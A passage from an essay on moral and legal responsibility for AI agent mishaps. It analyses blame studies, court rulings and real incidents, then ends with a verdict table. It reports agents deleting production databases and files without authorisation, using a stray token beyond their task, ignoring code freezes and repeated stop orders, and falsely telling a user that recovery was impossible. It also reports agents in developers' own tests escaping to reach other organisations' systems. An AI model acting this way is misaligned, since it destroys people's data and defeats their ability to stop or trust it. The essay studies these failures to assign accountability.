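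*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a harder case, in which an agent that people have come to trust to settle a certain kind of dispute keeps running after its owner is gone. There may be no delegator left to answer for the outcome. Under Jiang and Naumov's approach, the person to answer would be whoever could have arranged a successor or a shutdown date, if they can still be found.

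### How people assign blame

Experiments suggest that people do sometimes blame the nearest human too much. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues gave participants descriptions of crashes in which a person and an automated car shared control. When only one had made a mistake, participants put more of the blame on that one, but when both had, they blamed the driver more than the car. The leader may therefore be blamed too much as well, because people can nearly always find some mistake in what a delegator did.

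By contrast, *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), a study of bail decisions, found that people blamed an AI program about as much as a human who did the same task. In its two experiments, with 200 participants each, people saw the human as having more of the duties that come with the task, but they expected both to justify their decisions. The program can't justify its decisions in the sense that matters here, since any justification it produces is more output for somebody to check. Blaming the program may also suit its makers. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, an experimental study of blame for AI, Stuart and Kneer (2021) expect that corporations will want to offload responsibility onto machines.

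The results may differ because the driver and the car shared one task, while the bail studies compared a person and a program doing the same task separately. None of these studies involved a language-model agent with a user, a deployer and a developer. They give some reason to fear that people will blame the user or the software and overlook the companies, but they don't show how people would divide the blame for Mira's leak.

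### Who is liable in law

Under strict moral answerability, a person owes an explanation for an outcome even if they were careful, but they can avoid blame by showing that they took care. This differs from strict liability in law, which may require them to pay however careful they were.

No general rule yet divides legal liability for an agent's acts among the user, deployer and developer. In June, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) described the question as wide open when consumers are harmed. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, found no clear answer for the agents that escaped from AI companies' tests and broke into other firms. Courts and legislatures have settled some narrower points.

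The most direct ruling on agents came on 4 August 2026, in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), it was the first time a federal appeals court had applied the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American anti-hacking law, to AI agents. Perplexity's browser includes an assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon argued that Perplexity was entering its computers without permission, and in March a lower court ordered Perplexity to stop.

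Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains why the appeals court lifted that order. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's own computer and sends them to Perplexity, which returns instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The judges therefore concluded that the user, with the agent's help, was the one who "accessed" Amazon's computers, and that Amazon was unlikely to win under this law or its California counterpart.

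The ruling doesn't make users liable for everything their agents do. The judges were deciding only whether to keep a temporary order, and they left open claims under contract or tort, the law of civil wrongs. They also acknowledged that the result might differ for an agent that has more autonomy or communicates directly with a website's servers. Tracing doesn't depend on whose computer relays the messages. A customer may have "accessed" Amazon in the legal sense without knowing anything about how the assistant chooses what to buy.

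Other rulings have gone against companies that offer AI to the public. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers. Both cases concerned what a system told people, not what it did through tools, but the German ruling suggests that a user's click may not excuse a deployer for its agent's letters.

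Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault, so the law rules out blaming the agent but doesn't decide which person is responsible. American regulators may take a similar position. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, writes that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat agents as independent actors.

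A victim who sues for negligence normally has to show that the defendant didn't take reasonable care. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether that is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties. If harm occurred despite reasonable care, the leader with a sound agenda would owe Mira an explanation, but Mira might have no negligence claim against her. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns that juries may instead treat an agent's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable, and as evidence that the safeguards were inadequate. That would treat bad luck as fault, which Baum and colleagues want to prevent.

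Under a European Union directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and its manufacturer is liable, even without fault, if a defect causes death, injury, damage to property or the loss of private data files. Loss of privacy isn't covered, so Mira couldn't claim under the directive merely because the organiser learned her secret. The European Commission also proposed separate rules on liability for AI but withdrew them in 2025.

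If the university is in the EU, data protection law is more useful to Mira. It gives health information special protection and lets people claim compensation for a breach that harmed them, including for distress. She would normally claim against the university, which decides how its staff use students' data, and not against the leader personally. If the deployer is also responsible for the breach, each is liable to her for the whole damage, and whichever pays can recover a share from the other. She therefore doesn't have to work out how to divide the blame before she is paid. If the university compensated her in full without telling her how the organiser found out, the leader would still owe her an explanation.

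## Judging real mishaps step by step

Mira's leak is an invented case, with a complete log and a clear chain of events. Accounts of real mishaps are patchier, and many begin with an angry post by the person who lost something. Someone judging them can still ask the same questions each time:

1. What did the delegator ask for?
2. Which reason did the agent's action fail to follow?
3. Could the agent have known that reason?
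4. Who gave it the access it used?
5. Who understood the risk beforehand?
6. What does the record show?
7. Who must answer, and to whom?

The tracking condition allows for some unreliability, so one disaster doesn't prove that a system never responds to its delegator's reasons. A judgment about tracking therefore applies only to the run being examined, unless there is evidence of a pattern.

### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

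PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live production database, which these firms relied on. The founder, Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, in which he wrote that the deletion took nine seconds.

The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A separate company makes Cursor, though Mallett (2026) wrote in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that Anthropic operates it. This mistake treats the developer and the deployer as one company, which makes it harder to see who could have known what.

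Crane had given the agent a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the service for trying out changes. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It looked for a token, a key that lets software act on an account, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then deleted the volume with a single command. The volume held the production data, and Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place.

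Nobody had asked for a deletion. The distal reason against it was that a repair to a test system must not destroy customers' live data. A current model could surely have stated that reason if asked, but the agent seems to have lacked the information that this volume belonged to production. It could have looked the volume up or asked Crane, so the tracking condition failed in this run.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it listed the rules it had broken. The agent wrote this list, which Crane calls a confession, after the event, so at best it suggests what to investigate. The rule it quotes forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, but deleting a storage volume isn't a git command. Perhaps the model read the rule narrowly while working and broadly when explaining itself to Crane. An investigator could restore a copy of the run, reword the rule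 to cover storage, and see whether the agent still deletes the volume.

Crane and Railway agree about the command but disagree about the token. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains and says that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed and that this one had access to the whole account. Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens he describes are limited to a workspace, a project or an environment. Only a login system for outside apps offers finer permissions, so Crane may well have had no simple way to make a token that could only manage domains.

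Freedom of the Press Foundation says the developer gave the model access to production, but on Crane's account nobody decided to do that. PocketOS left a key where the agent could find it, Railway had made the key more powerful than its purpose required, and Cursor let the agent search files and run commands. The agent was able to delete the database although nobody had given it the authority to do so.

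The dispute over the token affects who is at fault, but it makes little difference to the tracing condition. Crane writes that PocketOS would never have stored the token had it known what the token could do. Railway knew that such deletions were final. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on its support forum, a customer reports losing a volume on 13 April. A Railway employee replies that deletions through its programming interface are immediate and permanent, as its documentation states, and that the 48-hour recovery period covers only deletions in the dashboard. But Railway's staff had no reason to know that an agent at PocketOS could reach such a token. As with Mira, the facts needed to see the danger were split between different people.

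Crane has to answer to the rental firms regardless of who was at fault. On the Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had any record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to rebuild them from payment records, calendars and emails. Crane has a fair excuse for misjudging the token but a weaker one for misjudging the backups, because Railway had documented that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

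In Railway's partial response, Abdelwahab concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make clear how much access it gave, and writes that Railway now delays all deletions by 48 hours. Tom's Hardware took this as an apparent admission of some culpability. Users on Railway's forum were divided. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, sungkhum asked whether the company would fix its design, and another user replied that people who don't leave a key in a random file should be fine.

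Neither Crane's post nor Railway's includes an explanation from Cursor's maker. If the agent had the project's rules in its context and broke them, this was a compliance failure, and the provider has to answer for it. Crane also quotes Cursor's documentation as promising guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production systems, so Cursor's maker should explain why they didn't stop this one.

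Railway later recovered all the data. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. The recovery doesn't improve either verdict, because neither the tracking condition nor the tracing condition depends on whether someone can undo the damage.

### Replit and the freeze that did not hold

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted his live database after he told it to stop making changes. Fortune (2025) reported that he lost data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

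Reports differ on what kind of stop this was. Fortune describes a "code and action freeze" meant to protect live systems. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) mentions only Lemkin's instruction not to change code without permission. The deletion fits an instruction better, since the agent presumably couldn't have touched the database if software had enforced the freeze.

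The agent had access to the reason, because Lemkin had given it the instruction. There is also evidence that it had repeatedly ignored instructions in Lemkin's own project, whereas the earlier cases Crane lists of Cursor's agents ignoring instructions involved other users. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* reproduces a post in which Lemkin writes that he had gone back to Replit "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes". If so, the agent kept changing things whether or not he had declared a freeze, and so repeatedly failed something close to a counterfactual test, though an accidental one.

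The same post makes the tracing condition harder to judge, because it shows that Lemkin knew the freezes didn't work. Tom's Hardware reports that he complained increasingly about unrequested changes and made-up data in the days before the deletion, although he still seemed positive about the product at the end of the eighth day. So one person had both seen the agent's main weakness and known how much the data mattered.

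He seems not to have realised that carrying on made the outcome partly his responsibility. Dhaka Stream quotes him asking afterwards how anyone could use the product for live systems "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database?" This is a reasonable complaint about Replit, but he could have asked himself the same question on the eighth day.

In Lemkin's defence, Replit had made the risk hard to see. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* includes an article that says he built the whole application on Replit, using Replit's own database, and warns that people who program this way may misunderstand what agents can do. Someone who knows that an agent rewrites pages without permission may still not expect it to erase the records behind them.

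Replit supplied the agent, the database and the connection between them, so it was in the best position to keep the two apart. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and wrote that it should never have been possible. He accepted responsibility after the event, but his statement doesn't establish whether anyone at Replit knew beforehand that the agent could delete live data during a freeze. If someone did, the accident would trace to that person's neglect. It is therefore doubtful whether this case meets the tracing condition, although it comes closer than PocketOS does.

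After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that he couldn't reverse it. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation describes a rollback feature that also covers database changes, and Masad said that a restore took one click. According to the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, the agent's false statement delayed the recovery. Some headlines called the statement, and the test results and data that the agent reportedly invented, a cover-up. That assumes an intention to deceive, which the reports can't establish. A model may also give a plausible wrong answer because it lacks the relevant information. Either way, a delegator who has lost data should ask the vendor how to recover it, or read the documentation, before relying on what the agent tells her.

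Lemkin kept using Replit after what he called "mega improvements", according to SFist (2025). He may have been right to do so, but if the agent deletes live data again, he won't be able to say he didn't expect it, so the tracing condition will be easier to meet.

### An inbox too large for the instruction

Summer Yue is the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works to make AI systems do what people intend. She tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a small inbox for weeks before connecting it to her real one in February 2026. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. It started deleting emails anyway, and TechBriefly (2026) reports that she lost more than 200.

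Willison quotes her as explaining that the real inbox was so large that the software summarised the conversation and lost her instruction. This is plausible, since Wang and colleagues later produced the same kind of failure on purpose. But the explanation is incomplete, because Willison also describes a screenshot in which she orders the agent to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, the last time in capitals, while it continues to run commands.

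A summary can explain why the agent forgot to ask first, but not why it kept going after these new messages. Perhaps the software held them back until the agent had finished what it was doing, which would be a translation failure. Or the model may have received them and carried on, which would be a compliance failure. A log of the model's inputs would show which happened. Yue doesn't claim to have the full explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find and might have missed one.

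The run failed the tracking condition twice. The agent first acted against a limit that had probably dropped out of its text, then continued against orders she was giving at that moment. The second failure is more serious, because a person who delegates can tolerate a lot of misunderstanding if she can stop the agent.

Yue had granted the agent access and set up the computer it ran on. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Before starting, she had done much of what a careful delegator should do, including testing the agent on an inbox that didn't matter. But that inbox was apparently too small to trigger a summary, so her weeks of good results didn't show how the agent would handle long conversations.

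A professional in this field didn't understand the agent well enough to meet the tracing condition, but the knowledge she lacked wasn't deep. She needed to know that a summary can drop an instruction and that she couldn't stop the agent remotely. Somebody could have told her both in a minute, and she could have discovered the second by trying it. General expertise in AI is no substitute for knowing a few such facts about the product in use, so her case doesn't show that the condition is impossible to meet.

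She doesn't have to answer to anyone for most of the harm, because the emails were hers, though she may owe a reply to anyone whose message she lost. By installing the software herself, she also took on part of the deployer's role. OpenClaw's maintainers should still explain how its summaries treat a user's limits and why her messages had no effect, and it isn't enough for them to say that users run free software at their own risk.

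### Page numbers and a missing syllabus

In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. He returned to a message from Claude. According to Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026), Claude wrote that it had accidentally deleted his final syllabus for the current term and all the 2023 class notes in the top-level folder. Al Watan's *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026) reports that Claude had found one wrong page reference and hadn't completed the corrections.

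His request may have left some details open, but no sensible reading of it includes deleting a syllabus. His reason for keeping the file was also easy to work out, because the file's name contained the current term and the word "FINAL". So the run failed the tracking condition, though we don't know why.

Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, notes that nobody has disclosed which model or interface Baude used, and lists three possible causes: a misread instruction, a bug in the tools that handle files, and permissions that were broader than intended. The tracking condition applies to the whole system, so it fails even if the model chose the right action and a faulty tool did something else. But the repair depends on the cause, since better instructions won't fix a bug in a tool.

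The agent's apology doesn't help to choose between the three causes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes the agent as blaming its own carelessness. People call someone careless when that person could have paid more attention, but when applied to a model, the word fits all three causes about equally well.

In another respect the agent did better than Replit's. It reported the loss before Baude noticed it, named the files, and suggested that Dropbox, the storage service he used, might still have them. Dropbox did, and he got everything back. Lemkin's agent had stated just as definitely that recovery was impossible, so a reader couldn't have told from the wording which of the two statements was true.

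Renumbering pages requires permission to edit some notes, but not to delete whatever else is in the folder. Baude presumably gave the agent the broader access, although the reports don't describe what he was asked or what he agreed to. Cross recommends letting an agent write only to the files it needs and keeping backups where the agent can't reach them. Dropbox kept earlier versions of Baude's files outside Claude's reach. At PocketOS, one command removed the data and appeared to remove the backups too.

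Whether the tracing condition was met depends on why Baude had that protection. If he left the agent alone because he knew it might delete something and that he could restore it, he understood the risk and had dealt with it. If he just happened to keep his files in Dropbox, he was lucky. The second seems more likely, because he published the story as a warning. The condition shouldn't require much for a job like this one anyway, since a professor who can restore his notes in a few minutes doesn't need to study how language models work.

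Baude would owe his students an explanation if the loss had disrupted the course. Whoever made the interface owes him an explanation, and Anthropic owes him an account of the model's part in the loss. Neither Sina nor Al Watan quotes Anthropic.

### When the developer is also the delegator

In all four cases, the delegator relied on somebody else's product. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that agents in their own tests had left the test environments and reached other organisations' systems. In these tests, by contrast, the same company had trained the model, set up the software around it and given it the task. If divided knowledge were the only obstacle, these companies should have had no trouble meeting the tracing condition.

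The agents failed to follow a simple reason, which is that an exercise must not affect people who haven't agreed to take part. It is harder to say whether they could have known they were acting against it. An agent that mistakes an outside system for part of the exercise is wrong about a fact, whereas one that recognises a real organisation and continues is failing to respond to the reason itself. The tracking condition covers both failures, but training has to correct them differently. The Model Spec's new rule about side effects in apparent tests would help with the first.

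There is a good argument that such a test can satisfy the tracing condition even when it goes wrong. Testers run a new model to find out what it can do, so they can't fully understand it in advance. A chemist who tries an unknown reaction behind a safety screen is in the same position. She knows that she doesn't know what will happen, and she accepts the duty to contain it. Testers who take the same approach understand both the danger and their own responsibility.

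People can know a model well without knowing where its test environment connects to the outside world. In a large company, the researchers who write the tasks and the engineers who run the network may be different people, and each group may assume that the other has checked. The chain of people involved in the PocketOS case spanned several companies, but such a chain can also span several teams within one company. To meet the condition, somebody should have known how capable the agent was and what it could reach, and should have had the authority to stop the test.

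Expert understanding was therefore not enough to prevent these incidents. Either nobody had the particular knowledge that mattered, as with Yue, or somebody had it and the precautions still failed. Outsiders can't easily tell which, which is a good reason for developers to publish who approved the environment and what those people believed about it.

Deciding who must answer for what happened is easier. The developer can't blame a careless customer or a confusing supplier, so it owes a full explanation to the organisations its agents reached. Because those organisations had not chosen to use the agents, they also have a stronger complaint than Lemkin or Baude, who chose to use an agent and could have kept it away from anything valuable.

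### What incident reports leave out

In October 2026, a newspaper story seemed to add another case. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) relayed a report that an AI agent had erased the finished second season of a Swedish reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*. The original story, in *Aftonbladet*, said the production company had given an agent access to its server.

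The broadcaster, TV4, denied it. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that TV4 investigated and found human error and a failed backup, but no AI involvement. The raw footage survived, but the makers have to edit the season again, and the premiere has moved to 2027. TV4 was investigating its own programme, so an outside check would be welcome, but its finding is the best evidence available. On that evidence, this wasn't an agent mishap, and a count of agent failures based on the first headlines would have wrongly included it. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the claim as disputed from the start.

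Another case from 2026 is harder to classify. Cross describes a developer who told Claude Code in September to change only a test copy of some files and leave the originals alone. The agent reportedly deleted about 48,000 of the original files in 103 seconds, along with the local history that might have been used to restore them. The reported cause was a directory junction, a Windows feature that makes one folder lead to another. Nobody has independently verified the account, and TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* uses the word "allegedly". If it is accurate, the agent may have been trying to follow the instruction but was wrong about which files belonged to the copy. That would still be a tracking failure, but a different one from disregarding the instruction.

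Reports disagree on basic facts even in well-known cases. TechBriefly reports that Yue lost more than 200 emails and Gizmodo that she lost her entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes the agent only as trying to delete emails. Al Watan dates Baude's post to 5 November and Sina dates it to 6 November, possibly because of time zones.

Reports of one incident that all rely on the same post count as one piece of evidence. The accounts of Yue's inbox go back mainly to what she wrote on X. Incident databases have the same problem. The AI Incident Database lists three reports for PocketOS and qualifies its account with "reportedly". The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) is a short entry with a summary labelled "AI generated". Such entries are useful for finding cases, but they seldom record who understood what beforehand,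 which one must know to judge tracing.

Crane's account has limits as evidence, and so does Railway's. Crane had customers to satisfy and had already contacted lawyers when the post appeared, and Railway had customers to reassure. These interests don't make either of them dishonest, but Crane's post covers the vendors' mistakes in much more detail than PocketOS's own, and Railway admits several weaknesses in its post but also uses it to promote its products for agents. The command they both published is stronger evidence than any claim on which they differ.

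These cases can't show how often agents go wrong. Four famous deletions in about sixteen months would be a tiny share if people gave agents a million comparable jobs a month, but thousands more could have gone unreported. The victims were a founder, an investor, an AI researcher and a well-known professor, all of whom could easily find an audience. Someone who loses a folder of family photographs may tell only a friend, and a company may prefer to keep a similar loss secret.

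Reported mishaps also don't show how often delegation goes well, because people rarely write about routine successes, such as an agent updating page numbers correctly. Lemkin thought the agent had made his core pages much better on the day it deleted his database. To estimate the risk fairly, someone would need to count all the runs, including the uneventful ones, and check a random sample of them.

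The choice of cases also favours failures that are sudden and easy to notice. When an agent deletes a database, the owner usually knows at once that something is wrong. An agent that gradually turns away too many students does nothing newsworthy, and its delegator may never find out. Incident reports are therefore a poor guide to cases where an agent fails to track distal reasons through many actions that each look reasonable.

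### The verdicts

"Failed" under tracking means the run went against a reason the system should have followed. The tracing column covers what people understood before the run, not what they learned from it later.

| Case | Tracking | Tracing | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Failed. A repair to a test system destroyed live data. | Failed. PocketOS didn't know what the token could do, and Railway didn't know that an agent could reach it. | Crane to the rental firms; Railway, Cursor's maker and Anthropic for their parts |
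| Replit, July 2025 | Failed, apparently as part of a pattern of ignored freezes. | Doubtful. Lemkin knew that freezes didn't hold but seems to have put the responsibility on Replit. | Replit to Lemkin; Lemkin to anyone who relied on the data |
| Yue's inbox, February 2026 | Failed twice, first on the lost limit and then on the orders to stop. | Failed narrowly. She accepted the task of supervising the agent but lacked two simple facts about it. | OpenClaw's maintainers to Yue; Yue to anyone whose message she lost |
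| Baude's files, November 2026 | Failed, from an unknown cause. | Unclear. It depends on whether he was relying on his backup. | The interface's maker and Anthropic to Baude; Baude to his students if the course suffered |
| The 48,000 files, September 2026 | Failed on a matter of fact, if the account is accurate. | Unknown | Unsettled until someone verifies the account |
| Developers' own tests, 2026 | Failed. The agents affected outsiders. | Open. The testers were experts, but somebody also had to know what the environment could reach. | The developer, to the organisations its agents reached |
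| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026 | Doesn't apply. TV4 found no AI involved. | Doesn't apply | The people responsible for the files and the backup |
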